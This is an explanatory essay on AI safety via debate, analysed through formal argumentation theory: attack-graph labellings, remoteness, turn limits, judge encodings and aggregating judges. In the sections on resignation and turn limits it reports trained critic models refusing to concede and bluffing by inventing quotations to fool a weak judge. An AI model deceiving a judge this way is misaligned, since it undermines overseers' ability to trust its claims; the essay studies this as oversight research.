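*Equilibrium States in Numerical Argumentation Networks* (Gabbay and Rodrigues, 2014) uses this formula as one way to turn an attack graph into equations. A value of 1 means an argument is in, 0 means it is out, and anything between means it is undecided.

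C, E and F have no attackers in the bridge debate, so each has the value 1. A, B and D each have an attacker with the value 1, so each has the value 0. R therefore has the value 1 − max(0, 0) = 1, and the proponent wins.

Without E, B's only attacker is D, which is still worth 0, so B is worth 1. R is then worth 1 − max(0, 1) = 0, and the opponent wins by moving to B. These verdicts match the labelling's in both cases.

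### How long the game lasts

A winner can finish faster from some won positions than from others. The remoteness of a claim is the number of moves that remain when the winner hurries and the loser stalls. An unattacked claim has remoteness 0, and remoteness is even for claims that are in and odd for claims that are out. Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher proved that, for every argument the grounded labelling puts in or out, remoteness is one less than the argument's number in the scheme that Baroni and colleagues describe. Researchers in two fields had therefore been computing essentially the same thing.

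| Claim | Value with E | Remoteness with E | Value without E | Remoteness without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With E in the graph, the opponent attacks, the proponent replies, and the game ends after two moves. Without E, the best play is B, then D, then F, and after these three moves the proponent has no reply.

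Cedric Smith defined remoteness for games in general in 1966. *On Remoteness Functions of Exact Slow k-NIM with k+1 Piles* (2023) traces the procedure for computing it back to Charles Bouton's 1901 study of Nim, and from there to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Bowers and colleagues compute remoteness in the same kind of rounds that build the grounded labelling. The first round assigns 0 to the unattacked claims and 1 to the claims they attack, then deletes both groups. The next round does the same with 2 and 3 on the remaining graph. The rounds continue until no unattacked claims are left, and any claims that remain are draws. Keeping a count of each claim's remaining attackers avoids searching the whole graph again for newly unattacked claims.

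In the bridge debate without E, the first round gives 0 to C and F and 1 to A and D. Deleting these leaves B with no attackers and R with B as its only attacker. The second round gives 2 to B and 3 to R, and the procedure stops. It handles each claim and each attack only once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph. Fraenkel's 1997 paper contains much the same algorithm.

Remoteness is most useful on graphs with loops. Fraenkel draws a graph of three positions in which the player to move has two options, both losing positions for the other player. One ends the game. The other leads straight back to the starting position, so a player who keeps choosing it stays in a winning position without ever winning. A player can avoid this loop by always moving to a position whose remoteness is one lower than the current one. An acyclic graph has no loops, so the player can choose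 any attacker labelled "in" and still win.

A longer win is also more fragile. Sánchez Galán and Xu (2026), in *A remoteness formula for generalized Wythoff games*, study games in which each attempted move succeeds with a fixed probability *p*, and a failed attempt passes the turn to the other player without changing the position. They proved that under best play the chance of winning depends only on *p* and the remoteness. For remoteness *n*, their recursion works out to

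½ − ½(−*p*/(2 − *p*))ⁿ

for the player to move. If one move in ten fails, the opponent in the bridge debate has about a 17% chance with E in the graph and a 77% chance without it. At remoteness 1 the chance would be 91%, and as the remoteness grows it approaches 50%. The favourite stays the favourite at every distance, as long as *p* is above zero. As a model of debate this is probably too forgiving, since a debater who fails to produce an answer seldom gets another turn to try.

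### A judge who rejects an unanswered claim

The game on attackers has so far involved no judge, and a claim with no attackers stands automatically. A judge, however, may disbelieve a claim even when nobody replies to it. Suppose the proponent states that the load test used twice the weight of any legal lorry, the opponent does not reply, and the judge suspects that the proponent made it up. The proponent wins under the last-unrefuted-claim rule, but the judge awards the debate to the opponent.

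Adding one kind of argument fixes this. The construction below is derived from the definitions given so far and is not a published theorem. *Representing Pure Nash Equilibria in Argumentation* (2020) gives a related encoding for games in normal form, which list the players' strategies and payoffs instead of a sequence of turns. That encoding uses an extended framework in which arguments can attack attacks, but ordinary attack graphs are enough here.

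Assume that the debaters strictly alternate, that there is a limit on the number of statements, and that at the end the judge names one winner on the basis of what the debaters said. (Irving and colleagues also consider debates with simultaneous turns, which these assumptions exclude.) A history is the full list of statements from the root claim up to some point in the debate. Build the graph as follows:

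1. Make every possible history an argument.
2. Let each history attack the one that is a single statement shorter.
3. Wherever a debate ends and the judge rules against the last speaker, add an argument called "judge rejects" that attacks that final history. Nothing attacks "judge rejects".

A history is labelled in exactly when its last speaker wins under best play from that point on, and out exactly when the other debater wins. For finished debates, this holds by construction. If the judge rules for the last speaker, the history has no attackers, so it is labelled in. If the judge rules for the other debater, the history has an unanswerable attacker, so it is labelled out.

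Suppose the match holds for every history that extends an unfinished history *h* by one statement. The other debater makes that statement, and so is the last speaker of the longer history. That debater can therefore win from *h* exactly when at least one of the longer histories is in. Since the longer histories are the attackers of *h*, this is also exactly when *h* is out. The number of statements has a limit, so working backwards from the finished histories covers every history, including the root.

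This is backward induction, the usual method for solving games in which players take turns and see everything that has happened. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets it out as an algorithm for games with any number of players.

In the bridge debate each claim can come up in only one way, so the seven histories correspond to the seven claims. If the judge doesn't believe E, the new argument attacks E, and E is out. B's two attackers are then both out, so B is in and R is out. Disbelieving E therefore has the same effect on the root claim as never having heard E.

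The arguments have to be histories because a judge may treat the same claim differently in different places. In the version of the debate where the laboratory's report F attacks both A and D, the proponent uses F to answer A and the opponent uses it to answer D. A judge might believe the report when the opponent uses it but not when the proponent does. Two histories that end in F can record this by having different labels, whereas a single point for F could not be both in and out.

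A history can only get longer, so this graph has no loops, even if the debaters repeat themselves. All four semantics therefore agree on it, by Dung's theorem. The graph also removes the ambiguity about whether Alaska and Bali attack each other, because the rules of the debate determine the arrows and nobody has to interpret the statements.

It matters that "judge rejects" appears only where a debate ends. Irving and colleagues expect their judge to be sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three, but they don't stop the debate at either point. If a debater may resign or stay silent, we can treat silence as one more statement, followed by the judge's verdict.

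The proof holds however good or bad the judge is. Even if the judge always sides with the longer speech, the labelling correctly identifies who would win a debate in front of that judge. The label on the root claim therefore depends on the judge as well as on the bridge.

Irving and colleagues describe best play with a chain of quantifiers in which there is a statement Alice can make such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice, and so on, after which the judge sides with Alice. Labelling the graph of histories determines whether this is true. Fraenkel repeats a short proof, which Mark Kac credited to Hugo Steinhaus, that one side must have a winning strategy in any such game. If the chain is false, negating it swaps "there is" and "for every" throughout, which gives a winning strategy for Bob. Both the proof and the encoding require a fixed limit on the number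 of moves.

The labelling takes time proportional to the size of the graph, which is enormous. With ten possible statements at each of eight turns after the root claim, there are 111,111,111 histories. Real debaters have far more than ten things they could say, so although the encoding is useful for proving things about debates, the graph is far too large to use for judging real ones.

### Where the three rules part

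On graphs with loops, the rules no longer agree on a winner. In the Nixon diamond, the last-unrefuted-claim rule never applies, because both players always have an answer. The grounded labelling leaves both arguments, *q* and *r*, undecided, and the game is a draw. The minimax formula reduces to *v*(*q*) = 1 − *v*(*r*), and as Gabbay and Rodrigues point out, any two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 satisfy it. Either argument can therefore win, depending on the solution. On a loop of three arguments, the only solution gives each of them ½.

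Fraenkel warns that on a loop of two positions, calling one won and the other lost passes every local check, even though both are draws. Caminada's test for labellings is the same kind of local check, so it allows three labellings of the Nixon diamond, while the game has only one outcome.

The gap affects verdicts too. In the earlier example, where *r* and *q* attack each other, both attack *c*, and *c* attacks *d*, the preferred semantics accepts *d*. Every solution of the formula that uses only 0 and 1 also gives *d* the value 1. But the defender of *d* cannot force a win, because the first player moves to *c*, the second moves to *r* or *q*, and the two can then alternate between *r* and *q* forever. So on graphs with loops, the game matches the grounded semantics and can differ from the preferred one. If a time limit ends such an exchange and the last speaker wins, the result depends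 only on whether the number of turns is odd or even.

Allowing the judge to declare a tie causes a different problem. Fraenkel distinguishes a tie, where the game finishes with no winner (as in noughts and crosses), from a draw, where play never finishes. An acyclic graph has no undecided arguments, so it has no label for a tie. We can add one by giving each tied history an attacker that also attacks itself. This attacker can never be in or out, so both it and the history are undecided. The grounded labelling then gives the right result throughout the tree, with undecided meaning that neither side can do better than a tie.

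But the self-attacking arguments are loops, so Dung's theorem no longer applies. There is still only one complete extension, because every other argument's label follows from the labels of its attackers, so the grounded and preferred semantics still agree. The stable semantics has no extension, because each new argument's only attacker is itself. A single possible tie anywhere in the tree is enough to rule out a stable extension, even in a line of debate that no sensible player would choose.

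Payoffs between 0 and 1 are more common in practice. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, for example, the payoff was the share of a model's eight votes. The minimax formula still works if the last speaker's payoff in each finished debate is the probability that the judge sides with them. If the judge in the bridge debate would accept C with probability 0.9, E with probability 0.6 and F with probability 0.7, then A has value 0.1 and D has value 0.3. B has value 1 − max(0.3, 0.6) = 0.4, and R has value 1 − max(0.1, 0.4) = 0.6, so the proponent wins six times in ten.

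The three labels cannot express this. If anything strictly between 0 and 1 counts as undecided, then every claim in the debate is undecided, including R. Rounding each of the judge's probabilities to 0 or 1 first works better. As long as none of them is ½, a claim is worth more than ½ exactly when all its attackers are worth less than ½, which is the labelling rule again. Here C, E and F round to 1 and R is labelled in, so the labelling correctly picks the favourite. It does not show how narrow the advantage is, because R would get the same label if the proponent were certain to win.

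Gabbay and Rodrigues also discuss another formula, which multiplies 1 − *v*(*y*) over all the attackers of a claim instead of using only the strongest. With values of 0 and 1, the two formulas agree on any acyclic graph. With the judge's probabilities above, the product formula gives B about 0.28 and R about 0.65, because it counts D and E together against B. A debater who can make only one reply has to choose between D and E, so the product is not the minimax value of this game.

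## The verdict of one transcript and the verdict of the whole tree

Dung's theorem is about a whole attack graph, and the match between labelling and best play also depends on every reply that either side could make. The judge of an AI debate sees only the transcript, the single line of statements that the two sides actually made. The bridge debate has three complete transcripts:

| Transcript | Last speaker and winner | Same winner as the whole graph? |
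|---|---|---|
| R, A, C | proponent | yes |
| R, B, E | proponent | yes |
| R, B, D, F | opponent | no |

If we label a single transcript as if it were the entire graph, it is a chain in which each claim attacks the one before it. The last claim is labelled "in", and the labels alternate back to the root. On a single path, the last-unrefuted-claim rule therefore makes whoever spoke last the winner, regardless of what anyone said.

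In the last transcript, F is in, D is out, B is in and R is out. In the whole graph, R is in, because E puts B out. The proponent could have won by answering B with E, but chose D.

A player blunders by answering with an attacker that is out when one that is in was available. Only a player who must answer a claim that is out can blunder, and each blunder gives the other side the winning position. A finished transcript therefore gives the same verdict as the whole graph exactly when it contains an even number of blunders. There are none if both sides choose well, whereas a transcript with two blunders gives the right verdict only by luck.

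A clever debater can choose attacks that the other side is more likely to answer badly. If both players in the bridge debate choose at random, the opponent wins a quarter of the time. An opponent who always attacks with B wins half the time against a random proponent, because B gives the proponent a chance to go wrong and A does not. The labels don't show this difference, since A and B are both out. Irving and colleagues accept that real systems will only come close to best play. They hope that debaters near the optimum will still try to be honest, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

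Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go. An amateur who can't evaluate the moves can still count the score, and a game between two strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good. But a stronger player can win from a bad position, in which case the result reflects the difference in skill. The comparison works best when the debaters are equally strong, which they try to ensure by using the same network for both.

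### What resigning and switching have to do with the labels

In their holiday example, the labels change as follows if each statement attacks only the one before it:

| Latest statement | Alaska | Bali | Passport objection | Expedited service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice proposes Alaska | in | – | – | – |
| Bob proposes Bali | out | in | – | – |
| Alice says the passport will be late | in | out | in | – |
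| Bob says expedited service takes two weeks | out | in | out | in |

Every new statement reverses all the earlier labels, so the current labels are useful only if no further reversal is coming. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debaters decide when to stop. A debater resigns if they don't believe another statement would change the judge's mind.

If Alice resigns after the fourth statement, she concedes that, on the whole graph, the claim about expedited service is in. Either nothing attacks it, or every attack on it fails. Resignation enforces the half of the labelling rule under which a claim is in if all its attackers are out. A transcript can't establish this by itself, because it records only the attacks that someone made. The judge has to rely on the fact that Alice wanted to win and would have used a good reply if she had one. A debater who sees far enough ahead can resign much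 earlier. In the bridge debate, the opponent could resign as soon as the proponent states R.

The rule against switching enforces the other half, under which a claim is out if at least one attacker is in. One good attacker is enough, so a debater has to name only one, but must then stand by it. Suppose Alice answers Bali with Hawaii and we add Hawaii to the chain. Hawaii is in, Bali is out and Alaska is in, so Alice wins with the destination she has just given up. That is absurd because Hawaii competes with Alaska as well as Bali. If we add an arrow from Hawaii to Alaska, Alaska is out. The rule makes Alice lose when she switches, so a new proposal can't pass as a defence of the old one.

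The rule also prevents debaters from correcting blunders. If the proponent in the bridge debate could go back after F and say E, the judge would label five claims (R, B, D, F and E), and R would be in. But if both sides can always go back, the debate may grow until it covers the whole tree.

For the same reason, Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in any one of the other side's arguments. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Judges may find Irving's rule hard to follow. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, a judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one.

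### Debaters who don't resign

In a zero-sum game, a debater who resigns gets the same payoff as one who loses, while a debater who carries on may still fool the judge. Training seems to teach models to carry on. In one version of their prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it only when the judge rejected them. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

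Some experiments leave out resignation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters may not concede or abandon their assigned statement, and every debate lasts three rounds, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that a debate stopped. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a compromise. The critic reads the proposed answer and decides whether to agree with it before anyone argues, and a critic who agrees has in effect resigned at once.

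Even a debater who wanted to resign at the right moment might not recognise it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates among ten language models and privately asked each model after every speech how likely it was to win. The average answer rose from 73% to 83% during the debates, although the two sides' chances should average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%. When a model debated a copy of itself and knew that its chance was exactly 50%, its confidence still rose to 57%. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may judge their chances better. College debaters aren't much better calibrated. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, they put their chance of winning at about 65% on average.

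### What a turn limit does

A turn limit guarantees that the debate ends, even if nobody resigns and the exchange would otherwise loop forever. But it can leave standing a claim that the other side was about to refute.

In the full graph of the bridge debate without E, which includes B, D and F, R is out and the opponent wins. Suppose the limit is two statements after R, and the last speaker wins. The opponent says B, the proponent says D, and time runs out before anyone can say F, which refutes D. The proponent wins, just as if F had been deleted from the graph.

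Remoteness, the number of moves left when the winner hurries and the loser stalls, shows how long a debate needs to be. If the move limit is at least the remoteness of the root claim, the rightful winner can finish in time. If it is shorter, the result depends on who has the last permitted turn. The rightful winner can still win with their usual strategy if they have that turn, but if the other side has it, that side can stall until then and win by moving last. Without E, R has remoteness 3, so a limit of two gives the wrong winner and a limit of three gives the right one. A limit of one also gives the right winner, but the opponent could then win with A, even though C refutes it.

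Nobody knows the remoteness of a real question in advance. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. In a game with a limit of 100 moves, Alice can say that the game will take longer. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out, so they are debating whether the remoteness is above 100. However, pleading ignorance could become the best strategy for every question, which would make debate useless. A simpler check is to ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If it still swings with every new statement at the end, the debate was too short or isn't working.

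How much an extra turn helps varies between experiments. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. When the critic spoke last, it learned to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Giving the other side a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge without a rebuttal. With the ordinary judge, the extra turn made no difference.

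Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. But they had not trained their debaters to beat the judge, and both sides spoke simultaneously in the later rounds, so neither side had the last word. The last word probably matters most when a debater has learned to exploit a weak judge, which is also when a safety method is most needed.

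### Why a short debate can answer a hard question

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity to describe the power of best play. Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

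To make the comparison, they replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time:

- If the program works alone, it can answer only questions that are solvable in polynomial time.
- If one debater may supply evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. This class is called NP.
- Each further turn, starting with a second debater's reply, adds another "there is" or "for every" to the chain of quantifiers that describes best play. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE.

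For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom best play by both debaters gives the right answer. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, any such problem can be written as an alternating chain of this kind. Li and colleagues say that a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines already contained the idea that unlimited computing power could convince a polynomial-time judge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

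Debate needs such powerful players, even though the labelling takes only linear time, because the time is linear in the size of the graph of histories, which grows exponentially with the length of the debate. If there are two possible statements at each of 100 turns after the root claim, one transcript has only 101 statements, but a machine that labelled a billion billion histories per second would need about 80,000 years to label the whole graph.

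Computing the same labelling takes little memory. A computer can follow one line of debate to its end, run the judge, then step back and try the next branch, reusing the same memory. It stores only the current line and which branches it has tried. The time needed grows with the number of possible debates, but the memory grows only with the length of one debate. This is why the outcome under best play can be computed in PSPACE.

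Strong debaters remove the need for this search by choosing the right branch at each turn. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice states how many primes are below 2³⁰, about a billion, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, Bob picks again, and after thirty halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks to see if it is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start, since Bob then cannot win.

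The judge may not have to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called cross-examination, in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million two-input logic gates, the judge needs to read 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob points to, one for its output and two for its inputs.

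Dung's theorem lets us use the same method on an attack graph. Suppose Alice publishes a labelling of the bridge debate in which R is out. She must then label A or B in. If she chooses B, she must label E out, but E has no attackers, so Bob can point to E as the mistake. If she chooses A, he can point to C for the same reason. An acyclic graph has only one labelling that passes Caminada's test, so every other labelling has a mistake that the judge can check by looking at one claim and its attackers. In the Nixon diamond three labellings pass, so Bob couldn't object to any of them.

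All this assumes Bob can find the mistake. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), obfuscated arguments can prevent that even when both sides know a flaw exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater can always win in polynomial time, though for a more limited class of problems.

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob picks the branch at random, with probabilities based on how much each sub-claim matters, so he doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Suppose Alice supports a claim with a majority vote among 99 published papers and says two thirds of them agree with her. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts on her side, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about.

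If each of those papers rests on a similar vote, and so on for three levels, the tree ends in 970,299 claims. A random path reaches a false one with a probability of at least 1 in 64. A single transcript that Alice wins is therefore weak evidence, but about 300 independent runs have at least a 99% chance of catching a false claim. Repetition partly makes up for Bob's lack of skill, provided that Alice's argument doesn't depend on every detail being right.

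### Games in which one win is enough

Researchers in formal argumentation have faced the same problem of getting a reliable verdict from a discussion. In the standard grounded game, each move attacks the previous one, the proponent may not repeat a move, and whoever moves last wins. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* shows that the proponent can win a play of this game even if the root claim is not in the grounded extension. This happens in the bridge debate without E if the opponent attacks with A instead of B. The proponent answers with C and wins, although R is out.

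To prove that a claim is accepted in this game, the proponent needs a winning strategy. This is a tree that contains every possible attack by the opponent and one successful reply to each. In the full bridge debate, the tree has two branches, R–A–C and R–B–E. D and F don't appear in it because the proponent never needs them.

In Caminada's own game, the grounded discussion game, one play is enough to establish what would otherwise take the whole tree. The proponent says that a claim *has to be* the case. The opponent can answer that an attacker *can be* the case, concede a claim or retract an attack. The opponent must concede a claim once they have retracted every attack on it, and must retract an attack once they have conceded a claim that attacks it. These requirements match the two halves of the labelling rule, so the opponent labels a claim "in" by conceding it and "out" by retracting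 it as an attacker.

In the bridge debate, the proponent says that R has to be the case, and the opponent says that A can be the case. The proponent answers with C, which has no attackers, so the opponent must concede C and retract A. The opponent then tries B, the proponent answers with E, and the opponent must concede E, retract B and concede R. The play takes ten moves, two for each of the five claims. The result doesn't depend on how well the opponent chooses attacks, because R has no unanswered attackers when the opponent concedes it.

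The proponent can still lose by playing badly. If they answer B with D, the opponent replies with F, and the proponent has no answer to F and may not go back and play E instead. So although a win proves that the claim is in the grounded extension, a loss doesn't settle whether it is. To show that R is out in the graph without E, the opponent would have to win a new game defending B.

Caminada compares the two games with an earlier one that he designed with Podlaszewski, the grounded persuasion game:

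| Game | Does one win prove acceptance? | Can the defender of an accepted claim always win? | Moves needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grounded game | no | yes | can be exponential |
| Grounded persuasion game | yes | no | linear |
| Grounded discussion game | yes | yes | linear |

In the persuasion game, the proponent may need the opponent's cooperation, because an unlucky order of questions can block the proof of an accepted claim. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* describes games for the preferred and stable semantics in which one win is also enough. A win in these games proves that the claim belongs to at least one extension.

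A single play of the discussion game can be much shorter than a winning strategy in the standard game, because the strategy is a tree and has to repeat shared claims, whereas the discussion settles each claim once. By Caminada's formula for one family of graphs, a graph with 84 arguments needs a tree with 8,388,605 nodes in the standard game, while the discussion game takes 168 moves.

The debate that Irving and colleagues propose is closer to the standard game, since its transcript follows one line and a single win proves little unless the debaters are good. Switching to Caminada's rules wouldn't solve this for large questions. Those rules save work by not repeating arguments, but in the graph of histories no two lines of debate share an argument. With two options at each of 100 turns, 50 of them the opponent's, a proponent would have to answer about 10¹⁵ different lines of attack before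 the opponent conceded the root claim. For a question this large, a proof that didn't depend on the debaters' skill would be far too long for anyone to read.

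## Where a debate's attack graph is acyclic and where cycles enter

Dung's theorem guarantees a single verdict only if the attack graph has no endless chain of attackers. In a debate with turns, the order of speaking can ensure this. If each statement is treated as a separate argument and can attack only earlier statements, then following the attacks always leads further back in the debate and never returns to the starting statement, so the graph has no cycles.

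A limit on the number of turns makes the graph finite, and a finite acyclic graph is well-founded. Without a limit, each statement could attack the one before it forever, creating an endless chain with no cycle but two stable extensions. The game proposed by Irving and colleagues limits the number of turns, so its transcripts produce well-founded graphs as long as each statement attacks only earlier ones.

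This argument doesn't depend on the content of the statements, and it doesn't require each one to attack the one just before it. If the two sides in the bridge debate could return to earlier points, they might make their seven claims in the order R, A, C, B, D, F, E, and every attack would still point to an earlier claim. A statement may also attack several earlier ones, including some by the same speaker.

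Discussions on the debating website Kialo have an acyclic structure. *Who has the last word?* (2019) models them as trees of replies and finds that the share of justified comments depends strongly on the leaves, which are the comments nobody has answered. A comment may go unanswered because it is unanswerable or because nobody bothered to reply. The study also discusses ways to discount unanswered comments.

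Cycles enter when a graph records an attack on a later statement, or when it treats two statements as the same argument.

### Rival answers and contradictory claims

In the holiday debate, Alaska and Bali compete with each other. If we record both attacks, one of them points to a later statement and the graph has a cycle. The cycle doesn't change the verdict while Alice's passport objection stands, because the objection puts Bali out and so Alaska is in. Once Bob answers with the expedited service, both destinations are undecided.

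Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can compare any two destinations, so Alice can win a two-statement debate only by naming the best one. A judge who prefers Bali to Alaska would record only Bali's attack on Alaska, which removes the cycle. This works if the judge's preferences are consistent. But suppose the judge prefers Bali to Alaska for the weather, Hawaii to Bali for the shorter flight, and Alaska to Hawaii for the price. The three destinations then form a cycle, and whichever one Alice names, Bob can name one the judge prefers.

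The same thing happens with contradictory evidence. Suppose the proponent claims that lorries can use the bridge, the opponent cites an engineer's calculation that the main beam will crack, and the proponent cites a second engineer's calculation that it will hold. If arguments can attack only earlier ones, the second calculation is in, the first is out, and the proponent wins. But coming later doesn't make the second calculation stronger. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2011) point out in *Graduality in Argumentation* that when arguments are logical proofs, the attacks between them rest on inconsistency, which is symmetric. If we record the attacks in both directions, the two calculations and the root claim are all undecided.

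The proponent could instead have said that the first engineer used drawings of a different bridge. That attack goes only one way, because the first calculation is no evidence that the drawings were the right ones. Cycles therefore tend to arise when debaters deny each other's conclusions, and less often when they criticise each other's reasons.

Some methods ignore the order of speaking. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) have language models score every ordered pair of arguments by how strongly the first attacks or contradicts the second. Their multi-turn debates have 20 arguments each, and therefore 380 ordered pairs. An acyclic graph can contain at most 190 attacks, one for each unordered pair, so if a model gives a positive score to more than half of the ordered pairs, at least two arguments must attack each other and form a cycle. Misra and colleagues designed their scoring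 formula to handle dense and highly cyclic graphs.

### Repeated claims

Suppose one debater says that a shop is open, so the "closed" sign on its door must be wrong. The other says that the sign reads "closed", so the shop can't be open. The first replies by repeating the original argument.

If we treat the three statements as separate arguments, they form a chain in which the third is in, the second is out and the first is in. The first debater wins by saying the same thing twice. The second can then regain the lead by repeating the point about the sign, and so on until time runs out. If we instead treat the two identical statements as one argument, the graph has only two arguments, which attack each other, and both are undecided.

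Merging the copies seems fairer, since the repetition gave the judge no new reason to believe anything. But somebody then has to decide when two sentences make the same claim, and a language model can reword a claim indefinitely.

Merging copies of a claim creates a cycle when the claim comes back later in the same line of argument, or when two lines use the same two claims in opposite orders. Merging can also leave the graph acyclic. In the version of the bridge debate where the laboratory's report F answers both A and D, the two uses of F belong to different lines of argument, and the merged graph is still acyclic.

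If every statement answers the last one, debaters return to their own claims when the cycle has an even number of claims, as in the argument about the shop, but can repeat their opponent's claims when the number is odd. In an example from Caminada, a speaker defends *e*, the critic attacks it with *d*, and the speaker answers with *c*. But *e* attacks *c*, so the critic can now use *e* against the speaker. In Caminada's game for the preferred semantics, the critic then wins, because the speaker would have to both accept and reject *e*.

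### Merging several graphs

Two acyclic debates can produce a cycle when their graphs are combined. Suppose that on Monday the opponent cites the engineer who thinks the beam will crack, and the proponent answers with the engineer who thinks it will hold. On Tuesday the question is whether to close the bridge. The opponent cites the engineer who thinks the beam will hold, and the proponent, now arguing for closure, answers with the engineer who thinks it will crack. Each transcript contains an attack in one direction, so the combined graph contains both attacks, which form a cycle.

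Merging several judges' opinions about one set of claims causes a similar problem. Suppose three inspectors write reports A, B and C. Report A criticises the measurements in B, B criticises those in C, and C criticises those in A. Three judges each dismiss a different one of these criticisms as irrelevant.

| Judge | Attacks accepted | Reports that are in |
|---|---|---|
| First | A on B, B on C | A, C |
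| Second | B on C, C on A | A, B |
| Third | C on A, A on B | B, C |
| Majority vote on each attack | all three | none |

Each judge's graph is acyclic, and each judge accepts two of the three reports. But each attack has the votes of two of the three judges, so the majority graph is a cycle in which all three reports are undecided. Chen and Endriss give a four-argument example with the same majority cycle. They compare it to Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* even though each voter has a consistent ranking.

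They also proved that if there are at least as many arguments as judges, any independent and neutral voting rule that always preserves acyclicity must give at least one judge a veto over every attack. A rule is independent if whether an attack enters the merged graph depends only on the judges' votes on that attack, and neutral if it treats all attacks alike.

The proof has four steps:

1. Call a group of judges decisive if an attack enters the merged graph when exactly that group votes for it. Because the rule is neutral and independent, the same groups are decisive for every attack.
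2. Suppose that no judge belongs to every decisive group. Then we can find some decisive groups with no member in common, and we never need more groups than there are judges, because each group we add can rule out at least one more judge.
3. Take a cycle with one attack for each of these groups, and let each group vote for its own attack. No judge votes for the whole cycle, so every judge's graph is acyclic. But every attack enters the merged graph, which therefore has a cycle.
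4. A rule that preserves acyclicity must therefore have a judge who belongs to every decisive group. No attack can enter without that judge's vote.

Suppose an attack needs *q* votes out of *n* to pass, and every judge's own graph is acyclic. Each judge then rejects at least one attack in any cycle, so the attacks in a cycle receive at least *n* rejections in total. An attack that passes has at most *n* − *q* rejections, so a cycle of *k* attacks is impossible if *k*(*n* − *q*) is less than *n*. With seven claims and 100 judges, a threshold of 86 votes rules out every cycle, because 7 × 14 is 98. No single judge can veto an attack at that threshold. A threshold of 85 is too low to guarantee this, because 7 × 15 is 105. With only seven judges, an attack needs all seven votes, so every judge has a veto.

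Requiring unanimity always preserves acyclicity, since it can only remove attacks from each judge's graph, but it can overturn a verdict the judges agree on. Suppose B is the only attacker of R, and D and E are possible replies to B. One judge thinks only D answers B, and the other thinks only E does. Both judges therefore accept R, but neither reply has two votes, so B is unanswered in the merged graph and R is out. Chen and Endriss proved that, with four or more arguments, a rule must copy a single judge's graph if it is neutral and independent, always preserves a claim's acceptability, and adopts every attack that all judges accept and none that they all reject.

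A voting rule can avoid cycles by treating some attacks differently from others. Chen and Endriss describe a rule for two judges and two arguments that admits A's attack on B if either judge accepts it, but B's attack on A only if both do. Neither judge has a veto, and the result is always acyclic. The order of turns can also prevent cycles, for any number of judges. If they all assess the same transcript and vote only on whether each statement attacks earlier ones, the merged graph is acyclic under any voting rule. The rule is then biased towards later statements because it ignores attacks from earlier statements on later ones.

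### Unrolling a cycle

Young compares a cycle to a dialogue that never ends because the speakers can keep repeating themselves. Writing the dialogue out in full removes the cycle, because each repetition becomes a new argument, but it makes the graph infinite. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex rewrite cyclic graphs in this way. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, draw the result as a tree with the disputed claim at the root and a separate numbered copy of each attacker under the claim it attacks.

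A turn limit cuts this infinite tree down to a finite one, and Dung's theorem then gives it a single verdict. For two claims that attack each other, such as *q* and *r* in the Nixon diamond, the tree has only one branch. The verdicts at the first four limits are:

| Replies allowed | Line of play | Last speaker | Root claim *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *q*, *r* | opponent | out |
| 2 | *q*, *r*, *q* | proponent | in |
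| 3 | *q*, *r*, *q*, *r* | opponent | out |
| 4 | *q*, *r*, *q*, *r*, *q* | proponent | in |

All four semantics agree in every row, but the verdict they share reverses depending on whether the number of replies is odd or even, so we can infer from it only who had the last turn, not anything about Nixon himself.

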